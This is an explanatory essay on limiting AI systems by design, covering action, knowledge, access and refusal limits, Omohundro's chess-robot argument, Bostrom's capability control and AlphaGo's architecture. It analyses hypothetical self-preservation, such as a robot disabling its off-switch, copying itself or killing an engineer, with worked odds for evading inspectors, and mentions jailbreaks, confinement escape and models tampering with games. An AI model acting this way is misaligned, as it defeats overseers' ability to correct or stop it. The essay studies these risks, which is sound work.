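# Restricting what an AI system can do by design, from AlphaGo to today's frontier models

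## What it means to restrict an AI system by design

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built the computer program AlphaGo to play the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. It could not play chess, answer a question or send an email, so people who worry about powerful AI often cite it as a system that was both very capable and harmless. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023), puts it among the "least problematic" AI systems, as "capable but narrow and very controllable".

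Restricting an AI system by design means building the system, or its surroundings, so that it cannot or will not do certain things. This differs from monitoring the system and intervening when it misbehaves. Such a restriction need not be intended as a precaution. A pocket calculator cannot send email, for example, but nobody left email out for safety. For AlphaGo, we therefore need to establish what exactly kept it to Go and whether anyone meant that as a safeguard.

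### Narrow and general-purpose AI

Narrow AI works in one domain and cannot move to another unless its developers redesign or retrain it. General-purpose AI can do, or be adapted to do, a wide range of tasks.

A system is narrow, or domain-specific, if nobody can switch it to a different domain without redesigning it. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and its quiz-playing system Watson are both domain-specific. Deep Blue cannot sort mail or learn to do so from demonstrations, and Watson cannot drive a car. An average person, by contrast, can work as a cook, a driver or a babysitter after some instruction. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes narrow AI in much the same way: if the context or the required behaviour changes a little, a person typically has to reprogram or reconfigure the system before it works as well as it did.

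The test fits Deep Blue better than it fits programs that learn. Moving Deep Blue to another task would have meant writing another program. A learning program can stay almost the same while its developers retrain it on a different game, and whether retraining counts as redesign is a matter of choice. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) counts it as redesign. By its definition, a general system handles problems in different fields without fresh training, so AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, is still narrow although it plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. This seems the right choice for questions of safety, because what a system can do when it runs depends on the training it has already had. But narrowness is then a property of one trained system, and the next system produced by the same method may not be narrow.

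At the other end, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, applies "general-purpose" to models and systems that perform a variety of tasks instead of specialising in one function or domain. Language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and produce text, are obvious examples. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, is a less obvious one. The report includes it because people can adapt such models to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing peptides.

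European law draws the line differently. The EU's AI Act asks for "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. Nobody can list those tasks in full, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a rule of thumb. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, the usual measure of computing effort) and if it can generate language, or images or video from text. The rule gives way where the facts contradict it. The Commission takes the case of a model that a developer trains only for chess or video games, using 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold. If it generates none of the listed outputs and can do only that narrow set of tasks, it is not general-purpose. A model that transcribes speech, with the same amount of computing behind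 it, passes both parts of the rule, since it writes text. It still falls outside the category if transcribing is all it does competently. (The guidelines do not bind anyone; only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.)

Two categories may be too few to describe how general a system is. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out a proposal by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for five levels of generality in AI agents, meaning systems that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. The second level is mastery of a related group of tasks, such as board games, and the fifth is the whole range of human cognitive tasks. AlphaZero would plausibly reach the second level and AlphaGo would not. Two papers that use the "Levels of AGI" framework by Morris and colleagues both treat AlphaGo as a system for Go alone, but they rate its skill differently. *Towards Building Specialized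 Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the framework's table, which rates AlphaGo "virtuoso", level with at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults, while *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) calls it superhuman.

### What kept AlphaGo to Go

A system's action space is the set of outputs it can choose from. A Go board has 361 points, and on its turn AlphaGo could only choose an empty point, pass or resign. A language model's action space is text of any kind. Text includes computer code, so a model connected to a program that runs its code can carry out almost any operation a computer can perform. The Commission bases its rule of thumb on language for a related reason. It says that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of capabilities.

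The objective is the score that training pushes the system to raise. AlphaGo's objective was to win at Go, and a language model's objective in the first stage of training is to predict the next piece of text. An objective affects which of the available outputs a system tends to produce, but not which outputs are available.

Training data is the material a system learns from. AlphaGo learned from Go positions and games, so it had no information about people, computers or the fact that it was a program running on one.

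Limits that come from a system's training should be distinguished from limits on its action space, the set of outputs it can produce. AlphaGo's training and action space each restricted it to Go. The transcription model in the Commission's guidelines has been trained only to turn sound into text, but its outputs are words, so in principle it could produce any sentence in the language, including instructions for making a poison. Anyone relying on that model to stay narrow is therefore relying on its training alone.

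### Four kinds of limit

Designers who want to restrict a system have four kinds of limit to work with.

| Kind of limit | Why it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action limit | No available output does anything outside the task | A Go program can only name a point on the board, pass or resign |
| Knowledge limit | The system never learned something, or its developers removed it | Developers filter texts about dangerous viruses out of a language model's training data |
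| Access limit | The surroundings deny the system networks, tools or credentials | A coding agent runs on a machine with no internet connection |
| Refusal limit | The system could do the thing, but its training or a filter prevents it | A chatbot declines to explain how to make a nerve agent |

An action limit fails if somebody changes the system or what its outputs connect to. If an engineer had wired AlphaGo's output to a crane, the centre point of the board would have become an instruction to the crane, even though AlphaGo would still have chosen it as a Go move. The limit can also fail more subtly, when an output that is legitimate within the task has effects outside it. A system that can only choose among 361 points has little scope for such effects, but one that writes free text has a great deal, because any reply may persuade its reader of something.

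Knowledge limits fail when the filter misses relevant material or the system works out the missing information from what it does know. They also fail when someone puts the knowledge back by training the model further or pasting the missing text into a conversation. Further training is especially hard to prevent with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and modify.

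An access limit depends on what surrounds the system, and it can fail because of a flaw in the barrier, a careless configuration or a person who hands over a password. It also depends on the system's abilities, because a capable system may find the flaw or persuade the person. *Artificial Superintelligence*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2016), lists social engineering (the manipulation of people) and attacks on system resources among the possible escape paths for a confined AI. AlphaGo would have posed neither risk, even on an open network.

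A refusal limit leaves the ability in place and relies only on the system's trained behaviour or a filter that checks requests and answers. It fails when somebody words a request so that neither the training nor the filter catches it. Developers have made this harder, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. These safeguards are also easier to remove from open-weight models.

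One system can have several limits at once, so the same experts recommend layering safeguards. Layering helps most when the layers fail for different reasons. For example, persuading a model to stop refusing does not give it network access it lacks, but two filters that look for the same phrases may miss the same paraphrase.

### Two senses of "firewall"

People sometimes describe a limited system as "firewalled". In the strict sense, a firewall is hardware or software that checks each network connection against a list of rules and then passes or blocks it. People also use the word loosely for any barrier between a system and the rest of the world, including barriers that involve no network.

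A firewall in the strict sense, a network filter, is a partial access limit, because harmful content can still travel to an address that the rules allow. The word describes what kept AlphaGo to Go only in its loose sense, and even then it is a little misleading, since it suggests that a barrier held back an ability to do other things. Adding or removing a network filter would not have changed what AlphaGo was able to do.

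### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Designers also have to decide which property of a system to limit. Aguirre's essay distinguishes three: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at a task). Their initials match those of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can. Aguirre places AGI where all three properties overlap. A bot that bids in auctions has only autonomy, a small language model has only generality, and AlphaGo has only intelligence. Systems that combine two have wider uses and, in his view, carry higher risk.

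Scientists and officials met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, uses the same scheme with different examples. The 2021 version of AlphaFold has high intelligence in the narrow domain of protein folding (working out the shape that a protein takes) but lacks autonomy and generality. A robotic lawn mower has high autonomy but lacks intelligence and generality. The contributors regard both as easy to control. Their third example is a hypothetical self-driving car that outperforms every human driver. It would have autonomy and intelligence, but because its generality is low, they see a negligible risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Systems with all three properties are the hardest to control.

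The Singapore contributors pair each property with a way of limiting it. Sandboxing, which means running an agent in a closed-off environment, limits autonomy. Machine unlearning limits generality by suppressing what a trained model can do in a dangerous field. They suggest limiting intelligence by using systems no more capable than the job requires. Sandboxing is an access limit, and unlearning is a knowledge limit. Using a weaker system does not fit neatly into any of the four kinds, because it lowers performance at every task without ruling out any particular one.

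These ratings are judgements about control only. A self-driving car can kill a pedestrian even when its owner is fully able to switch it off. Aguirre acknowledges this when he compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. A tool such as a chainsaw isn't necessarily safe, but it lacks the tiger's inherent danger. The ratings also depend heavily on how broadly a domain is defined. The Singapore group uses the 2021 version of AlphaFold as its example of a system without generality, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose, even though it is also limited to molecular biology.

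### Why developers limit scope

Some reasons for keeping a system narrow are unrelated to danger. One is feasibility. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that the rules of a game limit its scope, which makes a game better to study first than the full complexity of reality. Another is cost, since developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch now takes hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A third is reliability. Developers can test a single-purpose system on the situations it is likely to meet, although it may still fail in unfamiliar ones.

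EU law provides a further incentive. Providers of general-purpose models have transparency and copyright duties, and providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. These duties don't apply to the developer of a chess program.

Misuse is a more direct safety concern. A criminal cannot misuse an ability that a system lacks. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new general-purpose models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

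The last reason is to prevent loss of control. A system that can act in only one domain has few means of resisting people who want to correct it or switch it off. This argument is strongest for a system with an action limit, such as AlphaGo, because none of its outputs could be an act of resistance. It is much weaker for a system with a narrow task but a wide choice of actions, such as a robot whose only objective is to win at chess but that can also move around the room. Writers on AI safety were already debating the robot example in 2008, eight years before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol.

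## The chess robot argument, 2008 to 2014

The chess robot comes from *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro published in February 2008. Omohundro opens by asking what harm a chess-playing robot could do. *The Basic AI Drives* argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to behave in harmful ways unless their designers take care to prevent it. He presented the argument that March in a ten-minute talk at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Memphis. Another speaker, Ron Arkin, had ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. Omohundro answered that a chess robot could do harm too. According to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that a chess robot designed without great care would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, break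 into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

The robot's harmful behaviour is supposed to follow from its chess goal alone. Nobody in the story programs it to defend itself or gives it any other aim.

### The assumptions and the steps

The argument rests on Omohundro's definition of an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions in the world that are most likely to accomplish it. The words "in the world" matter because they include actions other than chess moves. The robot also needs some ability to model the future effects of its actions. Without that ability, it could not foresee that it would miss games if someone unplugged it.

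The argument also requires a robot whose goal is to win actual games of chess. Omohundro imagines a counter inside the robot that records how many games it has won. If the designers tell the robot to make the counter as high as possible, it can raise the number without playing.

Finally, the robot judges every outcome only by that goal. Omohundro relies here on a theorem from economics that an agent should act as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, a numerical score for how desirable each outcome is. Otherwise it can lose resources and gain nothing. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never be better off. Omohundro expects that a system that can modify itself will remove such inconsistencies.

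A robot that is switched off wins no more games, so under these assumptions, preventing the switch-off raises its expected number of wins. Omohundro's restatement, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), extends this reasoning to murder. If an engineer will keep trying to unplug the robot, killing the engineer also raises the expected number of wins, and a score that counts only chess has no penalty for murder.

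The robot gains from protecting its goal for a similar reason. If the engineers altered it to play checkers too, it would play less chess, which counts as a loss under its current goal. More computing power would also improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so Omohundro sees a motive for breaking into computers and robbing banks. Better algorithms would help it in every later game.

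Omohundro reduced the point about self-protection to one sentence in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). He says there that his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to his friends, but that adult audiences had reacted with fury. Some objected that economics doesn't describe intelligence, and others that he was treating machines as if they were human.

Omohundro called these tendencies drives and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". As a remedy, he proposed in the 2013 version cooperative goals backed by laws and enforcement. He had much less faith in barriers. He said in Memphis that designers could deny a system access to its own code, but that an intelligent system would treat the barrier as a problem to solve if changing the code served its goal.

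### A worked example

Each of these steps compares two expected numbers of wins, so we can work through one with numbers. Suppose the robot plays one game a day and wins 80 percent of its games. Its score is its total number of wins. Each night there is a 10 percent chance that somebody switches it off for good.

Suppose first that chess moves are its only actions. The robot is certain to play on the first day, has a 0.9 chance of playing on the second and a 0.9² chance of playing on the third. Its expected number of games is therefore

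1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10

and its expected number of wins is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Better chess could raise that to 10 at most. No chess move affects what happens at night, so the best move in any position is the same whether the nightly risk is 10 percent or 50 percent.

Suppose the robot can also skip its game on the first day and fit a cover over its switch, which lowers the risk to 2 percent from that night onwards. It then has a 0.98 chance of surviving the first night, and if it does, it can expect to play 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 games. Its expected total is therefore 0.98 × 50 = 49 games, with 39.2 wins.

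| Available actions and choice | Expected games | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|
| Chess moves only | 10 | 8 |
| Chess moves only, with perfect play | 10 | 10 |
| Chess moves and the cover; the robot fits the cover | 49 | 39.2 |

The robot's skill doesn't affect the decision, because the win rate multiplies both sides of the comparison. If q is the old nightly risk and r is the new one, the cover is worth a lost game whenever 1/r − 1 is greater than 1/q. With q at 10 percent, r has to be below 1/11, or about 9.1 percent, so lowering the risk by one percentage point would be enough.

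The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same point with a robot that fetches coffee, in a public exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A human has some chance of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell says that the best plan for fetching coffee includes pressing the button, however small the chance of being switched off. This holds because pressing the button has no downside for the robot in his example. When self-protection does have a downside, a small reduction in risk may not be worth it. For example, the chess robot would give up more games to get a cover that reduced the nightly risk only from 10 to 9.5 percent than the cover would save.

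Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, replied that the robot no longer has a reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. The chess figures support him when a robot's goal has an end. A robot that values only today's game loses 0.8 expected wins by fitting the cover and gains nothing, since nobody will switch it off before night.

LeCun also thought that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave safeguards out of the objective. One safeguard might be a penalty for touching the switch, which would have to exceed 31.2 wins (39.2 minus 8) to deter the robot in the example. But if a better cover cut the nightly risk to 0.1 percent, the robot could expect about 799 wins, and the penalty would have to exceed 791. The designer therefore has to guess in advance how much the robot could gain from the forbidden act. Russell doubted that people would choose objectives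 so carefully. He pointed out that Facebook had once maximised clicks and later stopped. LeCun had mentioned the same case as evidence that objectives can be corrected.

### Broersen's reply

Ten years after the Memphis talk, Jan Broersen of Utrecht University attacked an earlier step in the argument. In *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on the blog of the research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, he first denies that existing programs have goals. In his view, the designers have goals, and the program works through possibilities they have laid out. He doesn't rely on this objection, however, because he accepts that speaking of a program's goals can be useful.

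Broersen's main objection concerns the search space, the set of possibilities a program examines when it looks for a good action. A chess program's designers define that space as the game of chess. The goal has meaning only relative to that space, so extra computing power cannot lead the program to a plan that involves anything outside the game. He calls such a step "impossible by definition".

Broersen then considers a program with a larger search space. If its strategies include actions outside the game, he says, we can expect it to find the tactics Omohundro describes. His example is a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, which someone also teaches to play chess. He says nobody should be surprised when it kills its opponent. Broersen thinks that introducing such a machine assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. Still, he has conceded a lot, because Omohundro defined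 an intelligent system from the start as one that acts in the world.

Both men could therefore accept both halves of the worked example. They disagree about whether a chess-playing system models and acts in a world larger than the game. Broersen says the programs people build do not. Omohundro assumes that any sufficiently powerful system would, and in his talk he included every system discussed at the conference, arguing that learning and self-improvement would lead nearly all of them to the same kind of architecture.

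This is the weakest part of Omohundro's case. A program that can only output chess moves cannot rewrite its own code, however well it plays, so it cannot use self-improvement to act outside the game. It also cannot treat a barrier as a problem to solve if it has no representation of the barrier. Broersen is right about ordinary chess programs, and his point also holds for AlphaGo, which came later.

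But his reply applies only to systems that stay within such a space, and people have good commercial reasons to build systems that can do more. A system also doesn't need a robot body to resist being turned off. The philosophy paper *The shutdown problem* points out that digital agents could copy themselves to new servers or block access to their power source. Language models have since tampered with chess games when researchers asked them to win and gave them access to the computer running the game.

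The disputed premise covers both what the system can do and what it can model, and limiting one may work better than limiting the other. A robot with a movable arm but no model of its switch has no reason to plan to cover it. It could still learn to obstruct the switch by trial and error, if robots that happened to do so won more games in training, whereas a robot with no means of reaching the switch could not.

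### Instrumental goals

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, gave the argument a more general form. He distinguished an agent's final goals, which it pursues for their own sake, from its instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it reach something else. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He observed that people don't normally have a drive to file their tax returns, but filing them helps with many other things they want.

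Bostrom's "instrumental convergence" thesis is that some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. For software, he considers keeping final goals unchanged more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself exactly may lose little when one copy stops running, but a change of goal would redirect everything it does afterwards.

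Bostrom attaches more conditions to the argument than Omohundro does. An agent that never expects to meet anyone able to exploit its inconsistent beliefs has little reason to correct them all. An agent may also find that acquiring more resources isn't worth the effort if they are hard to gather or rivals already hold them. But Bostrom doubts that a modest goal will keep an agent's behaviour modest. An agent asked for 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to check the count, as long as no other action had a higher expected value. This weakens LeCun's answer about the coffee, since a robot might keep itself running to make sure the coffee had arrived.

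Even if something would help an agent achieve its goals, the agent may not pursue it. The philosopher David Thorstad argues this in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Money would help him with many of his goals, he says, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Predicting a catastrophe requires showing that agents will seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is a much stronger claim than saying that power is useful. The chess robot argument partly addresses this objection by stipulating that the robot has one value and maximises it, but real systems may do neither.

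Some researchers have tried to close the gap with mathematics. Thorstad examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their illustration, an agent can enter a room on the left or right, or shut down. Each room contains several states that the agent can move between, but an agent that shuts down stays shut down. The agent's reward depends on its state. Whatever one believes about the rewards, at least as many ways of shuffling them among the states favour entering a room as favour shutting down. In this sense, avoiding shutdown is the best policy for "most" rewards.

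Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on shuffled versions of them. If shutdown is worth 3 and no other state is worth more than 2, the agent shuts down. If that 3 were swapped with a 1 in the right-hand room, the agent would go right, but we can infer nothing from this about the original agent unless its training could easily have produced the swapped values.

He also replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that the agent would tend to go there rather than enter either room. Designers could then make agents safe just by telling them about Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead see Dreamland as little different from shutdown, then counting the available states is a poor way to predict its behaviour.

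These objections seem strong against using the theorem as a forecast, but weaker against Omohundro's narrower point that an agent with one open-ended goal and the means to protect itself gains by using them. The theorem also applies only to decision problems that include shutdown as a state. The states in a Go program's decision problem are board positions, and none of them represents the program being switched off.

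### Bostrom's capability control methods

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) turned from how such agents behave to how to control them. It deals with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. Bostrom divides the possible remedies into capability control and motivation selection, which the Effective Altruism Forum summarises as restricting what an AI can do and restricting what it wants to do. Under capability control he lists boxing, incentive methods, stunting and tripwires.

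Boxing places the system where it cannot cause harm. *From: Superintelligence*, a set of reading notes on the book, separates physical boxing, such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals, from informational boxing, which might allow the system to answer only yes or no. Physical boxing is an access limit, while informational boxing is closer to the action limit placed on AlphaGo. A system confined to yes or no has far fewer outputs than a Go program, but it is not necessarily safer, because people ask the questions and act on the answers, and a superintelligent system could model what they would do with each one.

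Incentive methods leave the system able to do harm but arrange its environment so that it has instrumental reasons not to. Tony Zador, who took LeCun's side against Russell, appealed to such an incentive when he said that a robot that killed people would risk retaliation. The chess robot example shows roughly how strong the incentive has to be. Suppose inspectors may find the cover on the first night and, if they do, dismantle the robot at once. Its expected total is 39.2 wins if they miss the cover and none if they find it, against 8 if it leaves the switch alone. Fitting the cover is still the better plan unless the inspectors have more than about an 80 percent chance of finding it. Bostrom had warned in 2012 against relying on such reasons, because an agent that cooperates only while cooperation serves its goals will stop when circumstances change.

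Stunting reduces the system's internal capabilities. Withholding information from the system would be a knowledge limit, but running it on slow hardware fits none of the four kinds of limit, and neither does using a weaker system. Tripwires automatically detect and react to a failure of containment or an attempted transgression. Although designers have to build them in beforehand, tripwires belong more to monitoring and intervention than to restriction by design.

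Bostrom regarded all of this as a supplement to giving a system the right goals. One reason, which John Danaher explains in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), was that either family of methods would have to be in place before a system became superintelligent, because afterwards it might have a decisive advantage over people and be impossible to constrain. The other was that Bostrom considered it infeasible to restrain such a system forever, so a later chapter of *Superintelligence* turns to the problem of giving it values that it will follow once the restraints are gone. He expected this to be difficult, since nobody can list every possible state of the world and assign a value to each.

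Capability control can also make an AI less useful, because a box tight enough to hold a superintelligence may prevent it from doing much of value. *Superintelligence 13*, the notes for an online reading group on the book, adds that boxing, stunting and tripwires mostly stall a system, so a less careful developer could overtake the careful one with an unconstrained AI. The notes compare capability control to slowing down AI research, which gives people more time to look for a better solution.

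Bostrom's doubts concern systems with very broad abilities that somebody then tries to confine, so they don't apply directly to a program that never had those abilities. The chess robot isn't an argument against such a program either, because the robot has a narrow goal but a wide choice of actions. Its goal defines success but doesn't rule out any method of achieving it, whereas a narrow action space rules out methods whatever the goal is. A Go program with a badly chosen objective, even one that rewarded it for losing, could still do nothing outside the game. AlphaGo had both a narrow goal and a narrow action space, so its good behaviour isn't evidence that a narrow goal alone would have been enough.

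## How AlphaGo was built and why it could only play Go, 2014 to 2016

The rules of Go are simple. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player who surrounds an opponent's stones captures them. Yet computers played the game badly for decades. David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, recalls in the Lex Fridman Podcast's episode *David Silver* that in 2000 the strongest Go program lost to a nine-year-old who had given it nine free moves.

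One difficulty in building a Go program was the number of possible games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) gives typical figures of about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns per game, which makes roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible sequences of moves. The same calculation for chess, with 35 moves per turn and 80 turns, gives about 10¹²³. A program can examine fewer sequences if it considers only plausible moves, or if it stops early and estimates who is winning. Go players do both by intuition, and nobody had managed to write that intuition down as rules.

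DeepMind's researchers therefore tried to have a program learn it. They used neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. By December 2014, according to course notes from the University of Alberta, they had trained a network to predict expert players' moves, and a group in Edinburgh had independently done the same. DeepMind's early network won only 11 percent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program. The complete AlphaGo, which Silver and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2016, added more training, a second large network and a search.

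### The input and the training

AlphaGo's networks receive the board as a stack of 19 by 19 grids called feature planes, in which each cell holds a 0 or a 1. One plane marks the stones of the player whose turn it is, another the opponent's stones and a third the empty points. Eight planes show how recently each stone arrived. Most of the others hold facts that follow from the rules, such as how many liberties (empty neighbouring points) a chain of stones has, or how many stones a move would capture. There are 48 planes, so the input is 48 × 361 = 17,328 zeros and ones.

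The policy network turns this input into a probability for each legal move. DeepMind first trained it to imitate people, using 28.4 million positions from games between strong players on an internet Go server called KGS. For each position *s*, the training changes the weights *σ* so that the move *a* that the human played becomes more probable:

Δσ ∝ ∂ log p<sub>σ</sub>(a|s) / ∂σ

Here p<sub>σ</sub>(a|s) is the probability the network gives move *a* in position *s*, and Δσ is the change in the weights. Each change goes in the direction that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors. The best version's first choice matched the human move in 57.0 percent of the test positions, which it had not trained on. The best earlier result from another group was 44.4 percent.

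DeepMind did not use its most accurate network in matches, because it was too slow. That network took 55.3 milliseconds to evaluate a position, while the one in AlphaGo took 4.8. When Silver and colleagues put the slower network into the same search, it won only 5 percent of its games against the faster one.

Imitation teaches a network to play like the people in its data, whether or not they play well. In the next stage, DeepMind copied the policy network and had the copy play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, a procedure known as self-play. The result *z* of each game was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and no move earned anything before the end. The rule for changing the weights, now called *ρ*, is the earlier formula multiplied by this result:

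Δρ ∝ z × ∂ log p<sub>ρ</sub>(a|s) / ∂ρ

After a win, training makes every move the network played more probable, including any bad ones, and after a loss it makes every move less probable. Over 1.28 million games, good moves appear more often in wins than in losses, so the errors tend to cancel out. This stage took one day. The new network won more than 80 percent of its games against the imitating network and 85 percent against Pachi, which it played without looking ahead. According to lecture slides from TTIC, a computer science institute in Chicago, self-play dates back to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959, and Samuel saw his program's weights go round in cycles. A varied set of opponents may prevent this.

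The value network estimates who will win as a single number between −1 and +1. Its input is the same 48 planes plus one for the colour of the player to move. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, but it memorised their results, because neighbouring positions in a game differ by one stone and have the same final result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated over 30 million games of self-play and trained the network on only one position from each. This reduced the error on new positions to 0.234, close to the 0.226 on its training data.

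### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo combines its networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations by simulating many of them. The tree starts at the current position and has one branch for every legal move. Each simulation has four steps:

1. The search follows promising moves down the tree until it reaches a position at the edge.
2. If simulations have reached that position often enough (the threshold was 40 visits in the match against Fan Hui, described below), the search adds it to the tree. The imitating policy network supplies a starting probability for each legal move there.
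3. The search evaluates the position in two ways. The value network gives its estimate, and a small, fast policy plays both sides to the end of the game, which gives a win or a loss. AlphaGo takes the average of the two.
4. The search adds this evaluation to the running average of every move along the path and raises each move's visit count by one.

The fast policy in the third step predicts expert moves much less accurately, at 24.2 percent, but it needs only 2 microseconds per move.

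In the first step, the search has to balance moves that have done well so far against moves that it has hardly tried. It selects the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N<sub>total</sub> / (1 + N)

Q is the move's average evaluation so far, on the scale from −1 to +1. P is the move's starting probability from the policy network. N is the number of simulations that have tried the move, N<sub>total</sub> is the number that have tried any move from this position, and c sets how much the search explores. DeepMind used c = 5.

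Suppose a position has only two candidate moves, A and B, and 100 simulations have passed through it. The policy network gives A a much higher probability than B, and A has also done better so far.

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability P | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Visits N | 90 | 10 |
| Average evaluation Q | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Exploration bonus | 5 × 0.8 × 10 / 91 = 0.44 | 5 × 0.2 × 10 / 11 = 0.91 |
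| Total | 0.64 | 0.81 |

An average of 0.20 means winning 60 percent of the time, and −0.10 means winning 45 percent. The next simulation still goes to B because the search has tried it so rarely. If B's average stays at −0.10, B gets three simulations in a row. B's total is then 0.62 against 0.65 for A, so the search returns to A. But if each of those three simulations returns an evaluation of 0.5, B's average rises to about 0.04 and the search keeps examining B.

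When its search time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, because a few unusual results can distort a move's average value more easily than its visit count. It then keeps the part of the tree below that move for its next turn and discards the rest.

The policy network trained to imitate human moves worked better in AlphaGo's search than the stronger network trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play favors the single best one. Self-play therefore improved AlphaGo mainly through the value network, which learned from the stronger network's games.

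### Results

DeepMind ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo and other Go programs, with about five seconds per move. AlphaGo on a single machine won 494 of its 495 games against the other programs. It won 77 percent of its games against Crazy Stone, one of the two strongest commercial programs, even after giving it four free moves. DeepMind used the tournament results to calculate Elo ratings, on which a lead of 230 points means winning about 79 percent of games.

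| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo on many machines | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo on one machine | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo on one machine, without the value network | 2,416 |
| AlphaGo on one machine, without the fast games to the end | 2,177 |
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 |
| Zen | 1,888 |
| AlphaGo's policy network alone, without any search | 1,517 |
| Pachi | 1,298 |

AlphaGo's strength depended heavily on combining its parts. The policy network alone was rated below the best commercial programs, and removing either method of evaluation lowered the full system's rating by more than 400 points.

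In October 2015, AlphaGo played Fan Hui, a professional who had won the last three European championships. AlphaGo won all five formal games, becoming the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. Fan Hui won two of the five informal games, which had shorter time limits.

The match against Lee Sedol followed in Seoul in March 2016, with a prize of one million dollars. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2016), reported the games as they happened in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*. AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth. Its 37th move in the second game surprised the professionals, and Google later put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Google gave the same odds for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, after which AlphaGo made a mistake and lost its lead.

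The *Nature* paper describes the version that played Fan Hui, and the one that beat Lee was stronger. According to Andy Okun's report on a talk Silver gave in China in 2017, both versions had a policy network and a value network. The analysis below covers the published design and probably applies to the later version too.

### What confined the program

AlphaGo had no input beyond the game. The feature planes described only stones and the consequences of the rules, so the networks had no information about who was playing. The software around the networks did track the clock, and it decided how long to search by rules that programmers had written. The networks' narrow input is a knowledge limit because it restricted what the system could learn.

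AlphaGo was narrowly limited even within Go. White receives extra points, called komi, to make up for playing second. The value network had trained only on games with a komi of 7.5 and had no input for a different value. DeepMind therefore used unusual handicap rules that kept the komi at 7.5 when it gave other programs free moves. The networks were also built for a board of exactly 361 points, so playing on a smaller board would have required changing them.

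AlphaGo's policy network was a statistical model of how strong human players choose moves, so it could estimate how likely a person was to play a given move. It contained no other information about people, and AlphaGo used it only to decide which continuations to examine.

AlphaGo could output only a move or a resignation, which is an action limit. Programmers imposed this limit in several places. The policy network gives probabilities only to legal moves, the search tree has branches only for legal moves, and the program plays a branch from that tree. Jan Broersen argues that a game program cannot find a plan outside its search space, and this is therefore true of AlphaGo. More computing power would have produced a larger tree of Go positions.

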